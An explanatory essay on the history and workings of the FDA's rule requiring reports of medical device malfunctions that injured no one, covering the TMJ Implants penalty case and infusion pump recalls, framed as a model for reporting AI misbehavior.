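# Reporting failures that hurt no one: the FDA's medical device malfunction rule and what it offers AI misbehavior reporting

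## How US law came to require reports of harmless device failures

A law that requires companies to report safety problems must specify what triggers that duty. Under a harm trigger, a company reports once its product has hurt someone or done some other listed kind of damage. A harmless-failure trigger also covers failures of a dangerous kind that harmed no one. Harm triggers are simpler to administer because injuries are rarer than failures and harder to overlook, and nobody has to estimate what might have happened. But the regulator learns of a defect only after it has hurt someone. A harmless-failure trigger can alert the regulator sooner, but it produces many more reports, and each one requires a judgment about how much harm the failure could have caused.

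Since 1984, US law has required medical device manufacturers to report two kinds of events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The first is a death or serious injury that one of their devices may have caused or contributed to. The second is a malfunction that hurt no one but would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again.

Lawmakers now face the same choice for artificial intelligence. AI misbehavior, meaning conduct by an AI system that its developer or user did not intend or authorize, may do no damage at first but considerable damage if it recurs. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires developers to report "critical safety incidents." Device regulators have four decades of experience, some of it discouraging, with how far such duties should extend to failures that hurt no one.

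### The agency, the devices and who reports

The FDA regulates medical devices, which range from bandages to implanted heart valves. The 1976 statute behind most of today's device law sorts them into three classes by risk. Class I devices are low-risk and get the minimum of regulation, such as registration. Class II devices, including most infusion pumps, carry moderate risk. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, are the riskiest, and a company generally needs FDA approval before it can sell one. The duty to report malfunctions applies to all three classes, although a 2007 statute provided for quarterly summary reports on many lower-risk devices.

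The duties themselves are in Part 803 of title 21, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021). A malfunction, in Part 803, is any failure of a device to meet its performance specifications or otherwise to work as intended, and the specifications include every claim in the labeling. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs treatment to prevent these. The document that goes to the FDA about any such event is a medical device report. Who has to send what, and to whom, varies a good deal:

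| Who | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions likely to kill or seriously injure if they recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer only |
| Hospital or other user facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the facility cannot identify the manufacturer | No duty |
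| Domestic distributor | Keeps records only | Keeps records only | Keeps records only |

"User facility" covers hospitals, nursing homes, outpatient clinics and surgical centers, but not doctors' offices or school nurses. Manufacturers normally have 30 calendar days to report after any employee learns of an event. The limit is five work days when the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

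The hospital row has an empty cell because Part 803 does not require hospitals to report malfunctions to anyone, even though a nurse who sees a ventilator failing and replaces it in time may be the only person who knows. Importers have to report malfunctions only to the manufacturer. eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* showed that rule still in force in July 2026. So apart from voluntary reports, which anyone may send, the FDA learns about harmless failures through manufacturers. Manufacturers hear of them from complaints, repairs and their own testing, and make the initial decision about whether a failure must be reported.

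### Complaint files, anesthesia machines and the 1984 rule

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA limited power to require records and reports from manufacturers, under section 519, but did not require any reports directly. For example, the FDA's requirements could not be unduly burdensome, and makers of class I devices had some protection against demands for information they did not have. The House committee report on the bill cautioned against reading these limits too broadly, because the government had to be able to protect the public from "potentially hazardous devices."

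That phrase became important later, when commenters thought the FDA had exceeded its authority in *Medical Devices; Medical Device User Facility and Manufacturer Reporting, Certification and Registration* (1995). The agency replied in the rule's preamble that Congress meant section 519 to cover potentially hazardous devices as well as those with confirmed hazards. The argument is reasonable, though in 1976 it rested on a committee's wording and list of examples, which put product defects next to patient injuries.

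The FDA did not use this power to issue a reporting rule for eight years. Until then it relied partly on voluntary problem reports, about 2,500 a year according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989). It also inspected the complaint files that its manufacturing regulations required companies to keep. LSU Law's *An Overview of the Medical Device Reporting Regulation* reports that, as of early 1984, inspectors had found that about one manufacturer in twelve had nobody responsible for complaints and one in nine did not investigate all complaints of malfunctions. One firm left material from lawsuits out of its complaint file, so the FDA did not know of deaths associated with the device. The firm then refused to hand over the material, arguing that a lawsuit is not a complaint. Another firm did not count a reported malfunction as a complaint until it had got the device back and confirmed the fault.

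The deaths of four people under anesthesia from Puritan-Bennett machines finally prompted approval of the rule. A House subcommittee planned hearings for September 1984, and on August 24 Representative Al Gore wrote to Margaret Heckler, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, asking her to appear and explain why the reporting rule had waited several months for her signature. Heckler signed it three days later. The FDA published it on September 14, and it took effect on December 13.

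Deaths prompted the rule, but it also covered malfunctions, to give the FDA early warning. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History* lists the regulation's goals as detecting and correcting problems in a timely manner, and a system that waits for an injury finds problems late. GAO made the case more directly in a 1997 review, calling malfunction reports "essential in alerting FDA to potentially serious device problems" before anyone dies or is seriously injured.

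For a death or serious injury, the 1984 rule required a company to telephone the FDA within five calendar days and follow up in writing within 15 working days. A malfunction needed only the written report. As LSU Law explains, a company had to report every reportable event, even if it had already reported one just like it or blamed the user. Reporting every event is more work than reporting each defect once, but it lets the agency see whether a failure keeps happening.

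There was one escape. A company could skip a malfunction report if it met five conditions together:

- nobody had died or suffered serious injury;
- the labeling specified the potential for death or the type of serious injury that might result;
- the labeling described the malfunction and the routine service that would correct it;
- the malfunction came no more often, and no more severely, than expected;
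- the company was not taking remedial action over it.

The first version of the requirement to report harmless failures let companies leave out dangers they had already disclosed and accepted. The current definition of a reportable event has no such exception.

### Congress rewrites the duty

The rule's early results were poor. In November 1989, GAO told Congress in testimony (*Medical Devices*, 1989, the same main title as its February report) that only about 25 percent of the manufacturers the FDA expected to hear from had reported in any given year since 1985. That does not prove the rest were hiding malfunctions, and GAO said it could not accurately determine how many companies were complying. It also found that the FDA's system could not handle the volume and types of reports coming in, and that the rule was not providing the intended early warning.

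GAO's *Improvements Needed in FDA's System for Monitoring Problems With Approved Devices* notes that hospitals had no duty to report device problems and rarely did, so Congress extended reporting requirements to them in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. From November 1991, hospitals and other user facilities had to report deaths and serious injuries, but they did not have to report malfunctions that caused neither, and they still don't. The Act also required distributors to report certain malfunctions to the manufacturer.

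In June 1992, Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which set a single reporting standard and wrote the malfunction test into the statute. The duty to report harmless failures no longer depended on how the FDA read a committee report. The amendments also widened the definition of serious injury. Previously, an injury that needed treatment to prevent permanent damage counted only if the treatment had to be immediate, and the amendments dropped that condition. They also let the FDA require reports of other "significant adverse device experiences" outside the listed categories.

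The FDA turned all this into a final rule in December 1995, after more than 300 public comments, and the rule took effect in July 1996. It set the 30-day and five-day deadlines and extended the duty to foreign manufacturers. The FDA dropped a proposed requirement that manufacturers run statistical trend analyses on their reports and describe the results every month. It decided that the benefit did not match the cost to industry, and that the agency could fairly cheaply run a computer program over the data instead.

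That left much of the work of finding patterns to an agency that was already behind. GAO's 1997 review found that the FDA, short of capacity, had prioritized death and injury reports and let almost 50,000 malfunction reports wait nearly two years for processing and review. Malfunction reports were supposed to warn of harm before it happened, but they give little warning if they are always reviewed last. The FDA's choice was understandable, and any regulator with too few reviewers will be tempted to make the same one.

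Two later changes were mostly administrative. A 1997 statute exempted domestic distributors from reporting and led to the end of a requirement that companies certify each year how many reports they had filed. The second change was electronic filing. For more than 20 years, the FDA had received reports on paper and typed them into its database before anyone could analyze them. It began to allow electronic filing in 2008, and the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2014) made it compulsory for manufacturers and importers from August 14, 2015, without changing the underlying reporting duties. Hospitals may still file on paper, partly because of the cost of electronic filing and partly because they send so few reports.

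### What a report contains, and what the public sees

Manufacturers file on Form FDA 3500A or its electronic equivalent. They identify the device, including its model and lot number if known, and classify the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. The form has room for a narrative and for standard codes describing what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient. The manufacturer also gives the date it learned of the event, whether it examined the device, what it found, and any remedial action, such as a recall.

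Most of this goes into the FDA's public *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, which has been online since 1999. According to its search page, it covers the past ten years, is updated monthly and returns at most 500 results per search; older reports are available as bulk downloads. Before publication, the FDA removes trade secrets, confidential business information and private medical details. It also removes the identities of the reporter and the hospital, so a reader can usually find out which company's pump failed but not where.

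The FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists 52,880 device records for 1999 and 2,888,001 for 2025. FDA staff wrote in an August 2024 notice that most reports are of malfunctions, so most now come from the requirement to report harmless failures.

That growth is not evidence that devices are getting worse. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate event rates, track them over time or compare devices. Nobody knows how many failures go unreported or how often people use each device, and nobody has verified that the device caused each event. A report gives investigators a lead, but it is not an admission of fault. Part 803 lets a company file one and still deny that its device contributed to the event.

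Failing to report can bring penalties, but the FDA relies mainly on cooperation. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, failing to file a required report is a prohibited act and makes the device "misbranded." The government can then seize the device, seek an injunction or prosecute. The Act also allows civil fines of up to $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before inflation adjustments. For reporting failures, those fines apply only if the company departed significantly or knowingly from the requirements, or if the violation put public health at risk. The FDA mentions legal sanctions in its history of the rule, then adds that it "relies on the goodwill and cooperation of all affected groups."

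### The position in 2026

The reporting duties in Part 803 have not changed in 2026, but related rules have. On February 2, the FDA's new Quality Management System Regulation took effect, replacing most of the agency's own manufacturing rules with an international standard, ISO 13485. The change affects how companies handle complaints, which is how they first learn of many malfunctions. According to a cover note the FDA has added to its guidance on the reporting rule, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), the complaint-handling requirements now come from clause 8.2.2 of the standard, with some extra FDA requirements for complaint records. The FDA considers the new requirements, taken as a whole, substantially similar to the old ones.

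The FDA is replacing MAUDE more slowly than planned. In March it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports on everything the agency regulates, and said it would replace MAUDE in May. The Capitol Forum, a subscription news service, was still using MAUDE in mid-July, when it published its *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026). The FDA's data page, which already has about 1.4 million records for 2026, also describes the move as still to come. After the move, outsiders should be able to search device reports back to 1986 and chart them, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The firm adds that AEMS retires some of the codes companies use in their reports but does not change what they have to report. Kenner (2026) reported in November, in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing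 when their products harm*, that the FDA still lets some companies combine events into summaries instead of reporting each one separately, under exemptions it never made public.

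## How a malfunction that hurt no one becomes reportable

A manufacturer that hears of a device failure must decide whether the device malfunctioned and whether the same malfunction would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. The FDA presumes that the malfunction will happen again, so the manufacturer does not have to decide whether it will. Without that presumption, a company could dismiss most harmless failures as flukes, and the duty to report them would have little effect.

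### How the company finds out

The duty to report starts when the company becomes aware of information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. That information can come "from any source," according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (as in force in June 2026). In its 2016 guidance, the FDA mentions phone calls, emails, reports from sales and service staff, scientific articles, internal analyses and legal documents.

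The FDA generally treats a company as aware of anything that any of its employees knows. Some commenters on the 1995 rule thought this was too strict. The FDA replied that manufacturers could train their staff to pass such information on immediately. It also counted repair technicians under contract to the manufacturer as employees. So if a technician replaces a burnt circuit board and tells no one, the company's 30 days to report may already have started.

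The company must then investigate the event and evaluate its cause. The FDA expects a good-faith effort to get information from the hospital, including at least one written request. It sets no minimum number of phone calls, but calls made when the company knows nobody can answer do not count. The FDA cannot make a hospital return the device, but a company may not close the file just because it never got the device. The company can still look at similar events, the device's history and how it was made.

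A case involving TMJ Implants, a maker of jaw-joint implants, addressed how much a company has to know before it must report. The company filed no reports on 17 events from 2002 and 2003 in which its products may have contributed to serious injuries. The FDA had learned of nine of these from voluntary reports, which it forwarded to the company after removing details that could identify the people involved. The company argued that it could not investigate properly or confirm that the devices were its own. The Departmental Appeals Board of HHS, the FDA's parent department, rejected that argument in its *Final Decision on Review of Administrative Law Judge Decision* (2008). The company could have reported what it knew, explained what it had been unable to find out, and even used the report to question whether it had made the device.

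### Deciding whether the device malfunctioned

A device's specifications include every claim in its labeling, so whether it malfunctioned often depends on the label. A battery labeled to last four hours has malfunctioned if it lasts only three. But if a hospital uses another company's component despite a label warning that it is incompatible, the FDA does not treat the resulting breakdown as a malfunction. The manufacturer would still have to report any death or serious injury that may have resulted.

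The guidance also compares two delayed operations in which the patients remain stable and unharmed. In one, the surgical team sets up the wrong size of device and needs time to find the right one. In the other, a suture breaks. The company has nothing to report in the first case because the device did not malfunction, but it may have to report the broken suture as a malfunction.

Witnesses may disagree about whether a device failed, as when a surgeon thinks it worked properly and a colleague in the same room thinks it didn't. The company has to weigh both opinions in its investigation. It must report the event unless it concludes that the device did not malfunction, or that a recurrence would not be likely to cause death or serious injury.

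A fault that a technician finds and fixes during routine service is still a malfunction. The 1984 rule exempted some of these faults, but the FDA said in the preamble to the 1995 rule that the company must report such a fault if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The same fault could next appear while a patient is using the device.

### Assuming that it will happen again

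Once the company has found a malfunction, it must presume that it will happen again. The preamble does little more than state this presumption, but there are good reasons for it. After a first failure, the company has only one data point from which to estimate how often the fault will return. It also has an interest in believing that the failure was a fluke, and other hospitals may have seen the same fault and told nobody. The drawback is that companies will report some failures that would never have happened again.

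The company still has to judge how dangerous a recurrence would be. The FDA gave five criteria in the 1995 preamble, and the FDA repeated them in its 2016 guidance. A malfunction is reportable if any one of them is true:

1. The chance that a recurrence would cause death or serious injury is not remote.
2. The malfunction affects the device in a catastrophic way that may lead to death or serious injury.
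3. The device fails to perform its essential function and becomes less effective at treating, monitoring or diagnosing, which could cause or contribute to death or serious injury.
4. The device is a long-term implant, or it supports or sustains life.
5. The manufacturer takes, or would have to take, certain actions under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act because of the malfunction, such as a recall.

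The essential function in the third criterion includes any use that doctors widely prescribe, even one not on the label. A diagnostic device can qualify even if it never injures anyone directly, because a wrong result may lead to the wrong treatment or no treatment.

Read literally, the fourth criterion would make every pacemaker malfunction reportable, even a trivial one. The FDA says in its guidance that it did not intend this for long-term implants, and that a company must report an implant malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. It does not make the same clarification for life-supporting devices such as ventilators, but it exempts any malfunction that is unlikely to cause such harm, so a company presumably need not report a loose label on a ventilator. The fourth criterion is best read as a strong sign that a failure in an implant or life-supporting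 device is dangerous.

### How "likely" came to mean "not remote"

The statute covers malfunctions that would be "likely" to cause death or serious injury. In ordinary English, "likely" means probable. The FDA's first criterion is much broader and covers any chance of such harm that is "not remote."

The FDA's rule used the word "likely" before Congress put it in the statute. According to LSU Law, the earlier regulation covered a malfunction that was "likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury" if it recurred, and Congress used nearly the same words for malfunctions in 1992.

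In 1991, the FDA proposed a standard based on information suggesting "a probability" that a device had caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A few commenters asked the agency to define this as a chance of more than 50 percent. Before the FDA finished the rule, Congress removed "probability" from the standard and required reports whenever a device "may have caused or contributed to" such harm, so the FDA dropped its definition and never adopted a 50 percent test. The FDA used the phrase "not remote" in its answer to other commenters, who had asked what "malfunction" meant.

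So the broad reading of "likely" is the FDA's own. The legislative history supports it only modestly, because the word Congress deleted concerned injuries that had already happened, and Congress kept "likely" for malfunctions. The rule's purpose supports it more strongly. A 50 percent test would exempt a fault that could be expected to injure one patient in three, which makes little sense in an early warning system.

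A company could reply that a 1 in 20 chance is not "likely" in any normal sense, and that the FDA cannot change a statute in a preamble. In the TMJ Implants case, the HHS Departmental Appeals Board held that an agency may rely on a preamble if it is consistent with the statute and the regulations. But the company would dispute whether "not remote" is consistent with "likely", and the Board did not settle that question because all 17 events in the case involved actual injuries.

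The FDA has not put a number on "remote" in the preamble or the guidance. It also has not set a threshold dose for radiation injuries, so a company whose machine gives a patient the wrong dose without visible injury has to judge what the same failure would be likely to do if it happened again. Leaving out numbers lets the rule cover tongue depressors and heart valves with the same words, but two careful companies could disagree about whether the same fault is reportable.

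### An example: 10,000 ventilators

Suppose a company has 10,000 ventilators in use. Each year, 1 in 500 shuts down without warning, and 1 shutdown in 20 seriously injures the patient. In the other 19, somebody notices in time. For any one ventilator, the chance of seriously injuring a patient in this way during a given year is:

1/500 × 1/20 = 1/10,000

The company can't call the risk remote on the basis of that figure, because it has to presume that the shutdown will recur. The presumption in effect replaces the 1/500 with 1. That leaves the 1 in 20 chance that a shutdown will seriously injure the patient, which would be hard to call remote. Across its fleet, the company can expect 20 shutdowns and one serious injury a year.

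Under a harm trigger, the FDA would hear nothing until the first injury. If the shutdowns are independent, there is a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the 20th power) that 20 of them will pass without an injury. The agency could easily wait more than a year to learn of a defect that had already caused 20 shutdowns. Under the malfunction rule, it should hear about the first shutdown within 30 days of the company learning of it.

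The company would hardly need this calculation for a ventilator that shuts down. The ventilator has failed at its essential function, and it is a life-supporting device, so the third and fourth criteria also point to a report. The calculation is more useful for devices whose danger is less obvious.

It also exposes a weakness in the test. Since the company presumes a recurrence, it ignores how often the fault occurs, and therefore how many devices are in use. The table keeps the failure rate at 1 in 500 a year and changes the other numbers:

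| Ventilators in use | Shutdowns a year | Chance that a shutdown seriously injures the patient | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 a year |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 20 | 1 every 10 years |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 every 100 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 a year |

The first and last fleets injure the same number of people. But the company with a million ventilators could more plausibly describe its risk as remote, since only 1 shutdown in 2,000 does serious harm. The company with 1,000 ventilators has a much weaker excuse for not reporting, although its fleet would injure someone only once a decade. A regulator that cared only about the total number of injuries would want a test that accounted for fleet size. But that test would require the company to estimate the failure rate, which the presumption was meant to avoid.

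### When a nurse steps in

The 1 in 20 figure in the example already accounts for nurses who notice a shutdown and act. Under FDA guidance, a company must still report a malfunction that a health worker caught before it harmed the patient, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The company should also confirm and record that the patient was not seriously injured.

The guidance leaves open how far a company may assume that someone will step in if the malfunction happens again. Nurses in a well-staffed intensive care unit may catch nearly every ventilator shutdown, but a patient who uses the same ventilator at home may have nobody in the room. A company that always assumed a rescue could argue that almost no malfunction needs reporting, so it would be safer to consider all the places where people use the device.

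### Similar devices, including some never sold in the US

The recurrence does not have to involve the same ventilator, or even the same model. A company must also report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury in a similar device that the company sells. The FDA generally considers two devices similar if they share:

- the basic design and the performance characteristics that affect safety and effectiveness;
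- the intended use and function;
- the classification and product code, which is the FDA's code for a type of device.

Two devices can count as similar even if they differ in minor features that don't affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA also suggests that companies consider the brand name and whether the devices reached the market under the same clearance or approval.

This rule can apply to a device that was never on the US market. Suppose a German company sells one ventilator only in Europe and a similar one in the United States, and the European model shuts down in a French hospital. US law does not normally require a report, because the FDA has never cleared or approved that model. But the company should report the shutdown if the same failure would be likely to injure someone using the American model. If the FDA has cleared or approved the device that failed abroad, the reporting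 rule applies as usual.

The reporting duty legally covers US-made devices sold only abroad, but the FDA generally does not enforce it for them unless it has identified a concern with the device. A company that stops selling a device in the US must keep reporting on it for as long as the company stays in business.

### After a malfunction has injured someone

A company may decide in good faith that a malfunction is harmless and then learn that it has seriously injured a patient. The FDA then presumes that the malfunction is likely to cause serious injury again, so the company has to report later instances, even those that hurt nobody. This partly makes up for the weakness over fleet size. The company with a million ventilators might not report the first few hundred shutdowns, but it would have to report those that happen after the first serious injury.

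The presumption, which comes from FDA guidance issued in 1997, lasts until the malfunction has caused no further death or serious injury for two years, or until the company shows with valid data that the chance of another is remote. The FDA recommends that a company that stops reporting after two years send it a summary of the data and the reasons for stopping. A company that wants to stop sooner can ask for an exemption, but must keep reporting until the FDA grants it.

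Two years without a serious injury can be weak evidence that a malfunction is safe. With 10,000 of the ventilators in the example, there would be about 40 shutdowns in that time and a 13 percent chance that none would seriously injure anyone. With 1,000 ventilators, there would be only four shutdowns and an 81 percent chance of no serious injury, even though each shutdown would be just as dangerous. The shutdowns would still be reportable under the five criteria, but a company with a less obvious fault could mistake luck for safety. This may be why the FDA still recommends that companies collect data on the particular device and malfunction rather than just wait for two years to pass.

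### Thirty days or five

Unless the FDA has allowed it to send summaries, a manufacturer must report within 30 days of having information that reasonably suggests a reportable event, so it cannot wait until it finishes investigating. If it learns more later, it has another 30 days to send a supplemental report. A company that reports a malfunction and then learns that the patient died must correct the event type it reported.

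Events that need remedial action to protect public health must be reported within five days. The five days start only when someone whose job involves collecting and reporting adverse events, or a manager of regulatory, scientific or technical staff, learns that such action is needed. The FDA explained in 1995 that it did not expect non-technical employees to recognize such a danger. The agency may also ask in writing for five-day reports on a particular kind of event, and the period then starts when any employee learns of one.

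Remedial action means action beyond routine maintenance to prevent a recurrence. Repairing one broken ventilator does not count, but redesigning the power supply for the whole fleet would. A company may discover a serious design flaw from a single failure, or notice from trend analysis that injuries are much more frequent than it expected. If it decides on a recall of the most serious class, where using the device has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm, it has five work days from that decision to report the event that led to the recall. Later events of the same kind follow the 30-day schedule again.

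The FDA originally proposed a three-day limit for what it called "imminent hazard" reports, but extended it after commenters asked for more time. It also said it did not want companies to delay a fix to finish the paperwork.

### Reasons not to report

The most important exception to the reporting requirement depends on medical judgment. Under Part 803, a company does not have to report a malfunction if it has information that would lead a medically qualified person to reasonably conclude that a recurrence would not be likely to cause death or serious injury. The same exception covers injuries if such a person could reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to them. Qualified people include nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as well as physicians. This part of the rule does not require the person to be independent of the company, but the company must keep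 the information that the person used.

A company also need not report an event caused solely by user error if the device had no other performance problem and nobody died or suffered serious injury. The FDA recommends keeping the information that supports this conclusion in the complaint file.

This is a significant gap in a rule meant to give early warning. The FDA says that user errors often reflect problems with labeling, the user interface or other parts of a device's design. For example, an infusion pump's buttons might make it easy to enter 50 instead of 5. If a nurse makes that mistake and catches it, the pump has worked as specified, so the company could treat the near miss as pure user error. The rule may therefore require reports about confusing designs only after a patient has died or been seriously injured.

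The remaining exceptions are less controversial. A company does not have to report an event that did not happen, and it can file a single report when several people tell it about the same event. If it receives information about another manufacturer's device, it must forward the information to the FDA with an explanation instead of filing a normal report.

### Can the company be trusted to decide?

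The manufacturer makes the first, and often the only, decision about whether a malfunction is reportable. It also has the most to lose from a report, which may attract regulators, lawyers and journalists. The standard is vague enough that a reluctant company can find a reason not to file, and an honest one can misread it. According to the trade publication Medtech Insight, Howard Holstein, a lawyer at Hogan & Hartson, warned at an industry meeting in 1991 that the FDA and a company might interpret "reportable event" differently. Holstein was worried about companies that would have to certify how many reports they had filed, but a company's mistaken interpretation can also endanger patients by keeping the FDA from learning about a dangerous fault.

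The FDA has tried to reduce the legal risk of reporting. Under its rules, neither a report nor the FDA's release of it is necessarily an admission of fault. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board noted that this provision was a response to industry concerns about product liability suits. The standard form carries a similar disclaimer, and a manufacturer may add its own, but a plaintiff's lawyer can still read the report.

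The main reply to the objection is that the manufacturer must record its reasoning, knowing that the FDA may check it later. Part 803 requires the manufacturer to keep a file with all documentation of its deliberations about whether to report. The FDA recommends including the name and title of the person who decided. The manufacturer must keep the file for two years or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, and FDA staff may inspect and copy it at any reasonable time.

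The TMJ Implants case shows that such checks can have force. The company relied on the medical-judgment exit. Its president, Robert Christensen, who had invented the devices, and two outside experts concluded that the 17 events did not require reports. The company argued that the outside experts had performed hundreds of operations with its implants, perhaps as many as a thousand. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board rejected the company's position. It held that a company relying on this exit must prove that it applies, and that the medical judgment must be reasonable under the legal definitions of serious injury and causation, even if the experts prefer other definitions. One expert had suggested that an infection with loose hardware was arguably "trivial" because it was "solvable," although a surgeon or other doctor had to intervene to solve it.

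The Board also thought the judge in the original hearing could reasonably have considered the experts' self-interest. Christensen was the company's president, and one of the other experts was a paid consultant who later joined its board of directors. The rule may allow an insider to make the medical judgment, but it doesn't require anyone else to accept that judgment.

TMJ Implants also argued that the duty to investigate was "utterly meaningless" if a company had to report whenever it could not rule out its device's involvement. The Board answered that the main purpose of an investigation is to establish the cause and severity of an event, for the benefit of the FDA and the public, and that deciding whether to report is only part of it. It said manufacturers "must err on the side of reporting" unless they can rule out their device's involvement. The Board upheld penalties of $170,000 each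 against the company and Christensen, but reversed a third penalty, against the company's regulatory manager. In *TMJ Implants, Inc. v. U.S. Dept. of Health & Hum. Servs* (2009), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed the penalties and held that deliberate indifference to the reporting requirements, or reckless disregard of them, was enough to support them.

The case is less reassuring about malfunctions that hurt nobody. The same exception to reporting applies to them, so the company would presumably have to prove that it qualifies there too. But when a patient has been injured, experts can examine what happened. After a harmless malfunction, they have to argue about whether the chance of harm next time is remote, so a company can more easily defend a poor judgment.

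An unreported malfunction that hurt no one is also harder to discover. For nine of the 17 events, the FDA already had a voluntary report, so it could see that the company had not filed its own. For a malfunction that a nurse caught in time, there may be no outside report, and the FDA would have to find the company's decision not to report in the company's files. Enforcement was slow even with outside reports. The company received the first of the disputed reports in October 2002, and the appeals court did not rule until October 2009.

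FDA inspectors can catch a company that recorded a bad reason for not reporting a malfunction much more easily than one that never opened a file on it. Companies must now keep written procedures for identifying and evaluating reportable events, but the FDA still depends on someone inside the company to recognize that a failure that hurt no one is worth writing down.

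## Infusion pumps: accumulated reports that led to regulatory action

Infusion pumps are the best evidence that the rule can work when companies do report. By April 2010, the FDA had received about 56,000 reports on these pumps in five years, most of them about malfunctions. It concluded that many of the problems came from poor design and changed how it reviewed new models. It is harder to tell how much reports of failures that hurt no one contributed to these decisions.

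### How a pump gives the wrong dose

An infusion pump delivers fluids such as nutrients, insulin, chemotherapy or painkillers into a patient's body at a controlled rate. A nurse, or a patient at home, enters the rate and duration. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) cites a market estimate of more than two million external pumps in US healthcare settings in 2006.

An infusion pump delivers the rate its software has recorded, so an error in that number can give the patient the wrong dose. The FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* describes a user who enters 10 milliliters an hour on a pump that records 100 because the keypad registers one keystroke as several, a fault called key bounce. Other pumps displayed a message that they were inoperable when nobody could find anything wrong with them. In that case, the patient may have to wait for the drug.

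Some pumps gave no audible alarm when a clamp blocked the tubing or air got into it, and others signaled a blockage that did not exist. False alarms are dangerous too, because people who hear a lot of them become less sensitive to the real ones.

A confusing screen can cause a wrong dose even when every part of the pump works. Suppose a pump needs the patient's weight in kilograms but the screen doesn't make that clear. If a nurse enters 154 for a patient who weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms), a dose based on weight will be 2.2 times the correct amount. The FDA also gives the example of a user who may turn the pump off instead of starting it because the "Start Infusion" key is next to the "Power" key.

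### What 56,000 reports showed

The FDA analyzed reports received from January 1, 2005, to December 31, 2009, and published the shares in a Federal Register notice (2010). The death count in the table comes from American Medical News (2010), and the injury count comes from HCPLive's *New Infusion Pump Regulations*. The malfunction count is 62 percent of 56,000.

| Type of report | Share of reports | Approximate number |
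|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 62% | 35,000 |
| Serious injury | 34% | 19,000 |
| Death | 1% | 710 |

The notice doesn't explain the remaining 3 percent. As with all medical device reports, these numbers don't prove that a pump caused each death or injury.

Companies conducted 87 pump recalls in the same period. Fourteen were Class I, the most serious type. Another 70 were Class II, used when the harm would be temporary or reversible, or when the chance of serious harm is remote. Pumps from more than one company had problems, and Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device center, said every kind of infusion pump on the market had been affected.

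The most frequently reported problems included software error messages, broken components, battery and alarm failures, and users' mistakes, which were listed under "human factors." The FDA concluded that many of the problems came from deficiencies in design and engineering, which could cause a failure directly or lead a user into error. Some manufacturers could not identify what had gone wrong in the events they reported, but later analyses showed that many of the problems were preventable.

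Many pump problems had been put down to human error, and doctors and nurses often thought they had mistyped the instructions, but FDA officials came to believe that software and design caused many of the problems (Associated Press, 2010). This is a good reason to collect reports in one place. A nurse who sees 44 on the screen instead of 4 will reasonably assume they pressed the key twice. It may take similar reports from several hospitals before anyone suspects the keypad.

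The FDA acknowledged that it had responded to pump failures largely case by case, and that this was inadequate because the same problems kept occurring. The reporting system collected 56,000 reports before the FDA changed its approach, so either the system did not give a very early warning or nobody acted on the warning early.

### Key bounce: from a warning to a new keypad

One of these faults occurred in the Alaris SE pump, made by a subsidiary of Cardinal Health. On January 12, 2006, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nonprofit that works to prevent medication errors, published *Double key bounce and double keying errors*. The article described problems with the keys on infusion pumps and recommended ways to prevent programming errors.

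In February, FDA inspectors found significant manufacturing and quality violations in the Alaris product line. FDA laboratories then confirmed the key bounce, according to the agency's *Safety Information about the Alaris Signature Edition Gold Infusion Pump Seizure*. A nurse who pressed 4 once could enter 44, and the patient would receive the infusion at 11 times the intended rate.

On August 10, Cardinal Health began a recall that the FDA classified as Class I. The company left the pumps in hospitals and sent warning labels and a list of precautions, which the FDA repeated in its *Class 1 Recall* notice. Nurses were to stand squarely in front of the keypad and count the beeps, since each beep meant one digit. They were also to check the screen against the prescription and, for the most dangerous drugs, ask a colleague to check the settings. These steps could catch an error, but they relied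 on busy nurses to compensate for a faulty keypad.

On August 25, US marshals seized about 1,300 pumps at the factory, and the company suspended production and sales. Medical Device Daily reported that the company had distributed about 140,000 of the pumps worldwide over 12 years. The FDA let hospitals keep using the pumps they already had because it feared that removing them would cause a shortage.

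The permanent fix took much longer. The company was already testing a less sensitive keypad in August 2006, but from February 2007 a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement with the FDA, barred it from making or selling the pump. CareFusion, which had taken over the business, announced in January 2010 that the FDA had lifted the ban. The recall ended that July, almost four years after it began, according to FDA data published in ICIJ's *Recall of Alaris SE Pump (formerly Signature Edition Infusion Pump)*.

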